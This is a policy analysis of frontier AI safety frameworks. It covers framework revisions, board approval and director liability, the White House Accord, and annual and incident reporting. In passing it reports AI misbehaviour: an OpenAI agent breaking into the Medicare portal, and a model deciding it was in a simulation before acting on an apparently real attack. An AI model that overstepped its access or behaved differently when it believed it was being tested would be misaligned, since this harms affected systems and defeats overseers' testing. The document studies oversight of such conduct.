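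Revisions can also weaken a framework. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August, xAI had dropped the commitment to outside testing and said only that it "may" notify law enforcement. Google DeepMind's September revision replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". The assessment found no clear justification for these changes. Either company may have had good reasons, but without an explanation readers can't tell whether it had learned something or wanted fewer obligations.

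### Anthropic's change to its pause pledge

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more capable models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Version 3 of the policy, released in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

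Anthropic explained the change publicly and at length, which the assessment contrasts with the revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind. Part of Anthropic's case was that a pause by one company may do little to reduce the overall risk if rivals continue without equivalent safeguards. Its 2025 policy already contained a version of this argument. That policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful developer had reached the same capability, because the risk Anthropic added "would be small".

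The assessment also links the change to an argument that overly rigid commitments can distort how companies assess risk. If one bad test result would stop a company's main project, its staff have a strong reason to choose an easier test or interpret the result generously. A more flexible policy could make it easier for them to report danger honestly.

Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a joint pause. It would require several well-resourced companies, including ones in the United States and China, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. The Future of Life Institute objects that the proposals don't define what would start the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

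One of the institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The concern is that when companies set their standards by their competitors' behaviour, one company weakening its safeguards allows the others to do the same without breaking a promise. A pledge to pause that applies only when a company has a comfortable lead binds the company only when pausing would hurt it least.

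Anthropic's argument is partly persuasive, since a company that would abandon its pledge under pressure does better to admit this in advance. But the old pledge was evidence to outsiders that Anthropic would give up a lot for safety, and a promise to consider pausing isn't. If the company wants to keep a condition about competitors, it could at least make it checkable by defining a significant lead, publishing the evidence about its rivals and naming who makes the judgement. The 2025 policy was a partial step, since it required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate if it lowered its safeguards because of a competitor.

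Even after Anthropic weakened the most important promise in its framework, the institute's reviewers still gave the framework the highest grade and considered it the most detailed.

### How much of the content the law should fix

The American state laws list the subjects a framework must cover but let each company decide what to commit to. The EU's code of practice requires more, including measurable thresholds. METR made several thresholds in its template more specific to meet this requirement, so legal requirements can improve how frameworks are drafted.

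Requirements can also become weaker during negotiations. METR's log of changes shows that the final code dropped the third draft's requirement to define acceptable risk in advance. It also reduced what companies had to tell the public. The final code does require a "state-of-the-art" framework, which it defines as going beyond best practice, but a regulator would have trouble proving that a particular framework fell short of that standard.

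The case for letting developers decide what their frameworks contain is strongest where methods are immature, as they are for testing. Governance already has established practices, so there is a stronger case for fixing that content in law. A law could safely require a named decision-maker and a public log of changes, because neither is likely to become obsolete.

Possible fines also give developers a reason to promise less, particularly in California, where what counts as a violation is still unclear, according to the SaferAI assessment. A cautious lawyer would advise a developer to replace "will" with "may" wherever possible.

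The evidence for this effect is mixed. xAI and Google DeepMind weakened their frameworks in August and September 2025, before California's law took effect. But both had signed the EU's code, and METR notes that signatories had been expected to comply with it since August, so legal caution could still have contributed. Competition could also explain the changes. Zhu's before-and-after comparison covers too few revisions to settle the question.

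SaferAI responds that legal exposure is part of the accountability frameworks are meant to provide. This is fair, but the exposure is only useful if companies keep making promises that a court could enforce. A legal minimum would help, because no company could avoid it by rewriting its framework. Above that minimum, a framework could separate binding commitments from research aims, so a company could announce an ambitious goal without risking a fine if the research failed.

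A law could set a fairly short minimum by requiring the framework to state four things for every risk domain: the threshold, the test that detects it, the result that counts as reaching it, and the safeguard that follows. Ash would have to address all four but could still choose what to write for each.

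## Getting the governing body's approval

"Board approval" of a safety framework can mean anything from sending the directors a copy to making them personally liable for it. Most leading developers give their boards a fairly weak role.

### What approval can mean

The main possibilities, from weakest to strongest, are:

1. *The board receives information.* Management makes the decisions and tells the directors about them. The directors can no longer claim ignorance, and they can replace a chief executive whose choices alarm them, but by then the model may already be in use.
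2. *A committee oversees the work.* A few directors follow the company's safety work through the year and question the staff who do it. They have more time than the full board and may learn of a problem before a launch. The EU's code of practice relies mainly on this.
3. *The board approves the framework.* The directors vote on the thresholds and safeguards, ideally before anyone knows which launch the rules will delay. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires this for cyber security.
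4. *The board attests that the company followed the framework.* Directors who have to vouch for the past year have a reason to ask for proof before they sign.
5. *Directors are personally liable.* A director who signs carelessly or dishonestly can face damages, a fine or a ban from running companies. This gives each director a reason to object even when the chief executive and the rest of the board want to go ahead.

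A stronger arrangement doesn't always include the weaker ones. For example, the directors of an Australian utility approve a yearly report on a risk program they may never have voted on. If directors are personally liable but have no committee, they could be punished for not knowing facts that nobody was required to tell them.

### Who approves at the leading developers

Anthropic's board approves the company's framework, although no American state law requires board approval. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, propose any changes. The board then approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to keep the company to its public mission.

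Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a *Risk Report* on the dangers of its models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and make the final decision on any development or release plans that depend on it. They then send the report, their decision and the staff's comments to the board and the Trust. Under the 2025 version of the policy, as the Future of Life Institute describes it, these decisions went to the board and the Trust before the company went ahead.

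The current policy has one important exception. A company can argue that its model adds little danger because competitors' models are already dangerous, which Anthropic calls *marginal risk analysis*. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. Requiring their approval here makes sense, because almost any developer could use the argument to justify almost any release. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, so the officer may decide whether the argument's role was major enough that the officer needs their approval.

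The Trust mostly reviews decisions about models. Apart from the marginal risk exception, it can demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of outside reviewers. It has greater power over the board, because it can generally elect and remove the directors who will make up a majority, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public. The Trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and would have to act through the directors it chose.

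The company's seven founders will also hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors, through a special share. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose two members are the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The governance rules in the scaling policy don't mention this committee, so its role in a release decision is unclear.

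OpenAI gives a board committee more direct power over releases. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said the committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison, the committee can also "reverse a decision or mandate a revised course of action".

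The committee therefore mostly reviews decisions, though it can also make them. A release goes ahead unless the committee intervenes, so its power depends on hearing about a problem in time. That isn't certain, since OpenAI says its chief executive met an Australian minister without knowing about the Medicare breach. In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit California and EU law. OpenAI (2026) calls the older framework the foundation of its approach, so the committee's role has presumably stayed the same.

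The committee's independence comes partly from its position within the OpenAI nonprofit. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, notes that the committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and owes its duty only to the nonprofit's mission. The committee's members may not consider shareholders' financial interests. The campaign is less sure about the committee's power in practice, and writes that it "supposedly" has a right to approve the company's actions.

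The other three companies have published much less about who decides. The Future of Life Institute's comparison covers their frameworks as they stood in 2025:

| Developer | Who decides on a release | Body above them | Does that body decide or review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Reviews, but decides when marginal risk plays a major role |
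| OpenAI | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board | Reviews, but can delay or reverse a release |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Internal councils, which a later version no longer names | No board committee identified | Unclear |
| Meta (2025) | A leadership team whose members are not specified | None identified | Unclear |
| xAI (2025) | Not defined | None identified | Unclear |

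### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

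1. *Internal controls.* The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. *An internal team.* The team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection are working and that the company fixes any problems.
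3. *An outside auditor or evaluator.* An independent organisation makes its own assessment of whether they are working.
4. *A board committee.* An independent committee of directors oversees the work and receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It must also ensure that the company fixes the problems they find.

For Meta and xAI, the fourth layer would add a board role that their 2025 frameworks lacked. It could also let directors hear from auditors without relying on the chief executive. But the committee would only provide oversight, since the Accord contains no safety framework for it to approve. According to an analysis on Mondaq, the Accord also doesn't prescribe how the committee should operate or what it must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

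The word "independent" could also mean less than it seems to. Under American stock exchange rules, a director can own many of the company's shares and still count as independent of its management. Such a director may be willing to disagree with the chief executive but still stand to lose a lot of money if a launch fails.

The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no penalties and assigns no federal agency to check compliance. The companies don't have to publish their audits, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or testing method. The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

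Existing law could still apply to a company that falsely claimed to be keeping the Accord. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, is already investigating several AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies to account. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which would be around the start of February 2027 if counted from its announcement on 4 October.

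The task force met the signatories on 3 December, with SpaceX attending in place of xAI, and they set the first deadlines. According to CNA, each company agreed to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by the same date.

These deadlines come in a slightly odd order. At a company that doesn't have a committee yet, management could choose the auditor a month before the directors who are supposed to oversee the audit first meet, and could write the standards without them. The committee could still replace the auditor or reject the standards, but a newly appointed director may be reluctant to start by undoing a month of work.

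### Which board should vote

When a developer is based abroad, it is harder to decide which company's directors should approve the framework. Suppose the fictional developer Ash trains its models in California and sells them in Australia through a subsidiary whose two directors are a sales manager and an accountant. Australian officials could easily penalise those two directors, but they couldn't stop a training run in California. The parent company's directors could stop it, but Australian officials would find them much harder to penalise.

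A sensible rule would require the board that controls training and release to approve the framework, and the local subsidiary to file it and pay any penalties. The EU's AI Act does part of this by requiring a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, who keeps the required documents and deals with the AI Office. The representative must give up the role if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act.

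The same problem arises inside large corporate groups. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, and xAI now belongs to SpaceX. If the parent company sets the launch dates and the budget, approval by a board of the laboratory's own managers would add very little, so the parent's governing body should hold the vote.

### Papers, dissent and urgent releases

Before the directors vote, they need more than the framework and a summary from management. At Ash, a useful set of papers would include:

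- the current framework with every proposed change marked and explained
- the latest test results for each threshold, including how close the models are to it
- every exception the company has made since the last vote
- the objections of safety staff and the outside reviewers' report, both unedited
- the launch dates and revenue that depend on the decision.

The last item may seem out of place in a safety paper, but directors can't resist commercial pressure that nobody has shown them.

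Anthropic already sends its board the staff's comments with each Risk Report. When a full outside review is required, however, the reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism could reach the directors up to 37 days after the report does. Anthropic says it will try to have these reviews finished before the board and the Trust do theirs, and may later require it.

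The minutes should record how each director voted and why. Under the model company statute that many American states follow, a director who attends a meeting counts as having agreed to a decision unless the minutes record an objection or the director promptly submits one in writing. A law on AI frameworks could also require developers to send any written dissent to the regulator with the framework. Some boards would then settle disagreements before the meeting so that every vote was unanimous, but a director who felt strongly would still have a safe way to tell the regulator.

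Most releases shouldn't need a board vote. If the directors have approved the rules, the managers named in the framework can release a model that meets them. A model that narrowly fails is harder to handle. Suppose outside testers get past Ash's filters 14 times in 1,000 attempts, when the framework requires fewer than 10. The launch is in four days, but the next board meeting is in five weeks.

A launch date isn't an emergency, and Ash's managers should be free to postpone it without asking anyone. Only directors should be able to waive the rule. They can act quickly. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a board can decide without a meeting if every director consents in writing. If even one objects, they have to meet, which they can do by video the next morning. The board can also give a committee the power to decide.

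Some releases can't wait for the committee's approval, such as a repaired version of a model that criminals are already exploiting. Ash's chief risk officer could approve the repair for seven days and tell the committee immediately. Ash would withdraw it if the committee didn't confirm the decision in that time. This shortcut shouldn't apply to publishing a model's weights, because Ash could never withdraw them.

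### What directors are liable for now

American directors already have duties that cover safety, but these are hard to enforce. Delaware courts rarely second-guess an informed business decision, and most large companies' charters protect directors from paying damages for carelessness. Since the *Caremark* decision in 1996, shareholders who sue over poor oversight have had to show bad faith. This usually means showing that the directors made no effort to set up a system for reporting a major risk, or knowingly ignored warnings from such a system.

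In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a case of this kind proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had been linked to three deaths. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it. A similar case against Boeing's directors followed two crashes that killed 346 people. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it.

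Approving a framework would give directors some protection, because it helps to show that they had a system for overseeing the risk. It would also create evidence against them, since a director who voted for a threshold and then read that a model had crossed it could hardly claim not to have known about the risk. This seems a reasonable trade for directors who take the warnings seriously.

These cases protect shareholders, not the public. Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, a type of company whose directors must balance investors' profits against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. But Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue over that balance, so someone harmed by a model couldn't sue the directors under this duty. A regulator would need its own legal authority to act.

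Australian courts have been stricter about what a director's approval involves. The directors of Centro, a property group, approved accounts in 2007 that listed well over A$1 billion of short-term debt as long-term. They had relied on management and the auditors. In 2011 the Federal Court held that they should have read and understood the accounts for themselves. But the penalties were light. The chief executive paid A$30,000, and the non-executive directors received no fine or ban.

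Heavier liability for directors could deter capable people from joining the boards that most need them. It could also encourage directors to approve a framework too vague for anyone to prove the company broke it. Penalizing directors only for attestations they knew were false, or signed without any checking, would avoid most of these problems. Directors who honestly misjudged a new risk would have less to fear.

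### Whether approval changes decisions

Boards should approve safety frameworks only if this leads to better decisions, and there are three good reasons to doubt that it will.

Directors may lack the expertise to judge a safety framework, since few of them have trained a model or tested one for dangerous capabilities. A director who runs a drug company knows a lot about trials that can stop a product, but less about whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested. Directors don't need to run the tests themselves, but they do need to know what result would stop a release, who checked the result and which staff disagree. They can hire an adviser to explain the rest.

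Directors may also share management's commercial interest. Anthropic expects a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's report. Mowshowitz reads its filing as a claim that the business will lose to its rivals unless its AI systems learn to improve themselves. A director who believes this will find it hard to vote for a pause. The trustees who choose most of Anthropic's directors have no financial stake in the company, which should help. But an exemption from stock exchange rules allows Anthropic to put its president, the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors.

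Even a board without a financial stake can lose to commercial pressure. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. This suggests that directors need support from staff and investors as well as legal power, although it didn't test a safety framework, since the board gave no specific safety reason. A framework that everyone had accepted in advance might give directors some of that support, because they could point to its rules when delaying a launch.

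The last concern is that directors will simply sign what management has drafted, as Centro's directors did. Evidence from banking suggests that it matters who reports to the board. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared banks' performance in the 2007–08 crisis. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and return on equity than those whose officer reported to the chief executive. Standard measures of good governance, such as having more independent directors, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse performance.

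Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. Between 1995 and 2010, companies with higher scores went on to have a lower risk of extreme losses, and those with high scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it. Neither study proves that the arrangements caused the results, since a cautious bank may both give its risk officer more power and avoid dangerous loans. Banks also have decades of data on losses, while AI developers have very little on catastrophes. Still, both studies support giving the head of safety a direct line to the directors.

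Attestation has a longer record in financial reporting. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executives and finance chiefs of American listed companies to certify their accounts. Wilfully certifying false accounts can bring up to 20 years in prison. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial under this rule. Although he had signed the accounts, prosecutors still had to prove that he knew they were false. Five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty over the company's accounting fraud, but a jury acquitted him in 2005.

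The same act requires managers to assess their company's financial controls every year. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared companies with slightly more and slightly less than $75 million of publicly held shares, which should be similar except that those below the line could delay the assessment. Companies that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, but the costs were high enough to reduce the market value of small companies overall. A required assessment can therefore change what a company reports, although AI has nothing like the accounting standards that guide managers in assessing financial controls. Frontier developers are also far larger than the companies in this comparison, so the cost should matter less to them.

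New York's cyber security rules for banks and insurers offer a more useful design. Since 2023, a company's highest-ranking executive and its head of information security have had to sign a yearly statement. They can either certify that the company materially complied or admit that it didn't, identify the failures and give a timetable for fixing them. In 2021, under an earlier version of the rules, National Securities Corporation paid $3 million after the state found that it had falsely certified compliance without fully introducing a required login protection. Nearly every company licensed by the state's financial regulator has to file, so there is no obvious comparison group for measuring whether the statements prevent breaches. But the option to admit failure would suit AI developers well, because a board that can only certify success has a strong reason not to look for problems.

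## Preparing the annual report

An annual report on a safety framework can show whether a developer kept its commitments and whether its safeguards got better or worse during the year. It is much too slow for warning anyone about an incident or a newly dangerous model, so a law that relies on it also needs reports with shorter deadlines.

### What the report should contain

The report should state whether the company kept each of the framework's commitments, broke it or had no occasion to apply it. Australia's infrastructure report doesn't directly require this. The "no occasion" answer matters because a company learns little about its rule for dangerous models in a year when no model reaches the threshold.

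Because developers can revise their frameworks several times a year, the report should assess each release against the version in force at the time. Otherwise a company could break a rule in March, delete it in April and truthfully report in June that it was complying with its framework.

For each departure, the company should give the rule, the dates, the person who allowed it and what staff did instead. Anthropic's scaling policy similarly requires the company's recurring Risk Reports to cover "noteworthy" cases in which its safeguards differed, even temporarily, from what the previous report described. Departures that are not "noteworthy" can still go unreported, so a law could require a count of all departures and details of the serious ones.

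The report should cover near misses as well as hazards that caused harm. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed this because an AI incident database with more than 2,000 entries tracked only tangible harms from systems already in use. Each entry needs the dates when the event began, when the company discovered it and when the company told someone outside. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained a key giving them access to models outside their assigned work. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning that its Mythos Preview model was exposed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). But this means of access had been open for several weeks, so a report that gave only the 90 minutes would make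 the company's monitoring look much better than it was.

Reporting how well safeguards worked is harder. Ash, the invented developer, promises that outside testers will get past its filters in fewer than 10 of 1,000 attempts. Suppose four quarterly tests produce 5, 8, 14 and 9 successful attempts. Ash could truthfully write that its filters met the standard at the end of the year, but readers would miss the failure in the third quarter. With all four figures, they could also see which changes need explaining. The rise from 5 to 8 could easily be chance. But a filter that testers beat 8 times in 1,000 on average would let through 14 or more only about one time in thirty, so Ash ought to investigate the third test.

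Such comparisons stop being useful when a test becomes too easy. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations of its models' research ability no longer detect improvements. When a developer replaces a test, it should run the old and new ones side by side at least once so that readers can relate the new results to the old ones.

Between its February and August 2026 reports, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons from a model that can "significantly help" attackers to one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The company accepts that its models may give relevant attackers significant help, but says they don't meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, but an annual report should still apply both wordings to the year's models, so that readers can tell whether the models or the rules changed.

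The report should end with the company's plans for the next year and the results of last year's plans. Anthropic keeps a public list of safety goals, its Frontier Safety Roadmap. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the goals aren't hard commitments, although the company says missing them would "reflect poorly" on it. The report should show last year's results beside the original goals, because a missed goal can embarrass a company only if readers can compare the two.

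Developers also need a place in the annual report to correct earlier reports. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors test and rate its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had not considered these platforms in its February 2026 report, which rated the risk as very low. In its August report, it changed the February rating to low.

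Anthropic used another model to search the exchanges, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but that other problems like it had become more likely. The second conclusion is useful to a regulator, and would have been left out of a form that covered only harm.

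All developers should answer the same questions. California's legislature called for "standardized" reporting in the findings of its act, but according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill prescribes no particular standards for what companies disclose. If one company counts every failed safeguard and another counts only those that led to harm, the company that reports more fully will look worse.

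### What to publish and what to file in confidence

A public report lets researchers, customers and competitors look for mistakes in it. A confidential report can include details that would help an attacker, such as how testers got past a filter, and the developer may be more candid about embarrassing failures.

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), developers' summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models are confidential. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict them to staff with a specific need to see them, and the public can't request them under the state's public records law. The legislature explained that disclosing them could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident.

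These summaries may reach very few people. The act lets the office and the attorney general pass incident reports and employees' disclosures to lawmakers, the governor and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. The office's yearly public report covers only incidents. A company could therefore describe a serious danger in a summary, and the office might never tell the public or the legislature.

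Kolt and colleagues suggest that who receives information should depend on its subject. Only governments would receive details of training methods and upcoming training runs. Information about risks, harms and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to any developer that contributed its own. Specialist agencies could handle the cyber and biological material. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that these categories overlap, because a method for controlling a model can also be a valuable trade secret. Governments would also need the expertise to understand the reports and the security to protect them, because a collection of every developer's weaknesses would be a target for theft.

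The simplest arrangement would be to send the regulator the full annual report and publish a version with marked redactions. California allows redactions on grounds such as trade secrets and public safety. Anthropic's policy allows redactions on similar grounds, but also requires the company to disclose that each redaction exists and to show the full text to at least 200 employees. Those employees can object if a redaction hides information that is embarrassing rather than dangerous.

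Outside reviewers can help too. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined part of Anthropic's February report, drew on five passages left out of the public version and on a separate confidential document. For the August report, Anthropic had a Claude model compare the draft with internal records. The model's review criticised the company for completely redacting one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave, when a less detailed account might have been safe to publish. A company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, but a regulator with the full text could easily check such a specific criticism.

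A company should never redact whether it followed its framework, how many times it departed from it, or how it rated each risk. For example, Ash can admit that it broke a rule on protecting model weights without describing the security weakness involved.

### How often developers report now

The table compares three existing arrangements with the proposed annual report.

| Report | How often | Published? |
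|---|---|---|
| California's internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | No |
| EU Code's framework assessments | At least every 12 months, or sooner if the framework may no longer be adequate or followed | Not required |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Every three to six months | Yes, with redactions |
| Proposed annual report | Every 12 months | Yes, with redactions |

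California lets a company replace the default interval with another reasonable schedule if it notifies the Office of Emergency Services in writing. The act requires a summary of "any assessment" but does not specify how often the company must conduct assessments or what they must cover.

A company on the default schedule should have filed three summaries by the end of September 2026. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the page that links to the state's filing portal, does not list how many summaries the state has received.

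The EU's framework assessments are closer in content to an annual report, and a serious incident can require an early assessment. The Code sets no deadline for sending these assessments to the AI Office, so outsiders have no reliable way to count them. It separately requires companies to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

Anthropic has published the most. It tried the format in a pilot report on whether its models might commit sabotage (Anthropic, 2025), then published its first full Risk Report in February 2026. The second, published on 14 August, covered the period to 15 July. That 30-day gap is the longest the company's policy allows.

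The policy requires Anthropic to publish a separate analysis, without waiting for the next regular report, when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model it uses only internally, the company must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

The August report ran to 186 pages. Mowshowitz, who was at first sceptical of the reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company had disclosed a lot of information it didn't have to, some of it alarming. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but he wouldn't have expected Anthropic to describe them all. The Next Web adds that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. This is a good argument for making such disclosure a legal duty, because at present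 the company that looks hardest for its failures gets most of the bad publicity.

Voluntary reports also let the company choose which hazards to discuss. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cyber security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, lists the four threat models that the company's policy requires: two kinds of biological and chemical weapons threat, misaligned AI and automated research. These don't include criminals using a model for cyberattacks, although incidents in cyber security evaluations led Anthropic to raise its rating for misalignment from very low to low. An annual report should cover every hazard the law names, even if the company considers some less important.

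Anthropic raised that rating to reflect its uncertainty, though it believed its arguments probably still supported "very low." A reader who saw only the two ratings might conclude that the models had become more dangerous, so a report should explain whether a rating changed because of new evidence or new doubts.

### Whether a year is too long

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. A company whose model could complete one-hour tasks at the time of its last annual report would then have a model that could complete eight-hour tasks by the next.

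The actual pace is uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which would mean roughly seventeenfold growth in a year. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, or about sevenfold growth in a year. METR's data since 2019 give a doubling time of about 196 days, or a little under fourfold growth in a year.

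METR also warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and an early version of Mythos Preview had already reached that level. The trend may therefore have sped up or slowed down among the newest models without the tests showing it. A model that can complete longer tasks isn't necessarily more dangerous, since it could get better at writing software without becoming more useful to someone building a weapon. But even if progress matches the slowest estimate, safety tests from the start of a reporting year may reveal little about the models in use at the end.

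An annual report can be due months after an incident. Under Australian infrastructure law, the reporting year ends on 30 June and the report is due by 28 September. An OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, which many Australians considered late. If the infrastructure timetable had applied to OpenAI, its annual report would have been due 18 days after that notification.

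That date also fell near the end of the reporting year, which shortened the wait for the report. A breach on 1 July 2026 would belong to the year ending 30 June 2027, so the report wouldn't be due until 28 September 2027, almost 15 months later. If incidents were spread evenly through the year, the average wait would be about nine months.

A late discovery could make the problem worse. If OpenAI had found the June breach in October, it would already have filed the report for that year. Australia's infrastructure report covers hazards that affected an asset during that year, so a company could argue that it never had to include the breach. An AI law should require each report to include events discovered during the year, however long ago they happened.

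Deadlines that start with an incident are much faster. Kodama and Chen list the periods in the AI laws:

- California allows 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- New York will allow 72 hours.
- The EU's code allows two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyber security breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It also requires updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

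If New York's deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 3 September at the latest. Under California's 15-day deadline, OpenAI's notification on 10 September would have been on time if it discovered the breach on or after 26 August.

Even a short deadline helps little until somebody notices the incident. A letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, describes an April 2026 incident that the company didn't detect for about three months. Anthropic began checking records of its evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In one case, Mythos 5 correctly identified that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then concluded that it was in a simulation.

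The annual report can show how long incidents went undetected. If a developer's typical detection delay grew from five days to forty, its directors would have a clear reason to spend more on monitoring, even if the company had reported every incident promptly after discovering it.

A yearly deadline also makes the directors consider the year's decisions together. Ash's managers might approve nine exceptions to the same testing rule, each for a sensible reason. Someone who saw the exceptions one at a time might not realise that the company had stopped following the rule. A director who approves a report listing all nine becomes responsible for enforcing the rule or changing it.

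The annual report does not replace prompt reports. Developers should notify the regulator of unauthorised access to other people's systems, theft of model weights and loss of control within days of discovering them. They should also send a risk assessment before releasing a substantially more capable model or using it extensively inside the company. If these reports waited for the annual deadline, the regulator would often learn about a danger too late to do anything useful.

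### What happened with modern slavery statements

Australia has required board-approved annual statements on modern slavery for several years. Its Modern Slavery Act 2018 requires organisations with annual revenue of at least A$100 million to describe the risks of forced labour and similar abuses in their operations and supply chains, what they are doing about those risks, and how they judge whether it works. The organisation's principal governing body must approve the statement, and one of its members must sign it. The organisation must submit the statement within six months of the end of its reporting year, and the government publishes it on a register.

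In 2022 a group of human rights organisations and academics led by the Human Rights Law Centre published two studies of these statements. *Paper Promises?* examined 102 companies that bought goods from industries with well-documented abuses: Chinese clothing, Malaysian rubber gloves, Thai seafood and Australian fresh produce. *Broken Promises* examined the second year's statements from 92 companies.

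| Finding | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Statement didn't meet all the legal requirements | 77% | 66% |
| Company failed to identify obvious risks | 52% | 43% |
| Company showed some effective action | 27% | 33% |

The second study also found that companies had not fulfilled 56 percent of the promises they made in their first statements.

The companies improved, but after a year of practice two thirds were still submitting incomplete statements, which their boards had approved. These figures don't represent all Australian companies, because the researchers chose high-risk industries. The organisations involved also campaign for a stronger law, and judging whether an action is "effective" is more subjective than checking whether a statement contains a required section.

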